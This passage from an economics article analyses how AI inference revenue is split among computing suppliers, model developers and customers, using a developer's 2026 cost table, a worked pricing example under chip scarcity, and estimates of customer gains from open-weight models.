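| January–September 2026 | Amount | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion | $100 |
| Computing and infrastructure | $18.8 billion | $57 |
| Staff and other operating costs | $15.7 billion | $47 |
| Operating loss | −$1.3 billion | −$4 |

More than half of what customers paid for answers went to the companies that supply computing, which pass much of it on to their own suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, and that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components has grown from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent. A good part of customers' spending therefore ends up with memory-chip makers rather than AI developers.

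Who gets the gains depends on how scarce chips are and how far ahead the best model is. Suppose customers value a million tokens at $3.00 from the leading model and $2.90 from its closest rival. Both models need the same amount of computing to produce those tokens, and it costs the computing supplier $1.00 to provide.

| Per million tokens | Plenty of chips | Too few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the customer | $1.10 | $3.00 |
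| Chip owners receive | $1.00 | $2.90 |
| Leading developer keeps | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Customer's gain beyond the price | $1.90 | $0 |

When chips are plentiful, the rival can sell at cost, so the leader can charge only 10 cents more. When chips are scarce, the rival will pay up to $2.90 for the computing, and the leader has to match that. In both cases the leader keeps only the 10-cent value of its lead. The rest goes to customers when chips are plentiful and to chip owners when they are scarce. If the closest alternative were an open-weight model worth $2.20, the leader would keep 80 cents in both cases.

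A developer that signed long contracts before prices rose can keep some of the gain from scarcity. Anthropic has such contracts, but in the third quarter it also paid part of its income to chip owners for expensive short-term capacity.

Some evidence suggests that owners of weights have nevertheless been gaining. The economist Brad DeLong describes an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from about 38 percent to over 70 percent within a year. At a 70 percent margin, serving customers would take 30 cents of each dollar of revenue. But Anthropic's total computing expense in the third quarter was 58 cents per dollar. The other 28 cents went mostly into creating models, and chip owners received that money too. As long as developers compete by training better models, much of the return on weights goes back into computing.

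Developers' shareholders also bear most of the risk. Tully counted $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's original filing and reported that the company cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. That is about $441 billion, or three times the $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit it had at the end of September. Kahn pointed out that its customers have made no comparable commitment. If revenue fell by a fifth and costs stayed the same, the company's loss per $100 of current revenue would grow from $4 to $24. If revenue rose by a fifth on the same capacity, it would make a profit of $16. Computing suppliers are paid the same in both cases, unless the developer can no longer pay.

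The two kinds of owner may also be getting harder to distinguish. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres that other companies run. It will then earn the return on those chips as well as on its models, but will also bear the loss if the chips become obsolete sooner than expected.

Customers' gains are harder to see because they do not appear in any AI company's accounts. According to Rijo, Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. These businesses presumably expected the answers to be worth more than they cost, though some may have misjudged this.

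Competition from free models adds to these gains. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the progress of open-weight models between early 2024 and spring 2026 gave customers of the OpenRouter marketplace benefits worth 18 to 49 percent of annual paid revenue. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how strongly customers respond to prices, and the data are insufficient to determine that.

A business keeps its gains from AI only while its competitors cannot match them. If one bakery chain cuts its costs with a rented model, its profit rises. Once every chain has done so, competition pushes down the price of bread and customers get most of the benefit. A chain that has reorganised its work in a way that others find hard to copy can keep its advantage for longer. Its extra income is then a return on organisational capital. Because neither the chain's own accounts nor the national accounts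 record that capital, the return would show up as factorless income.
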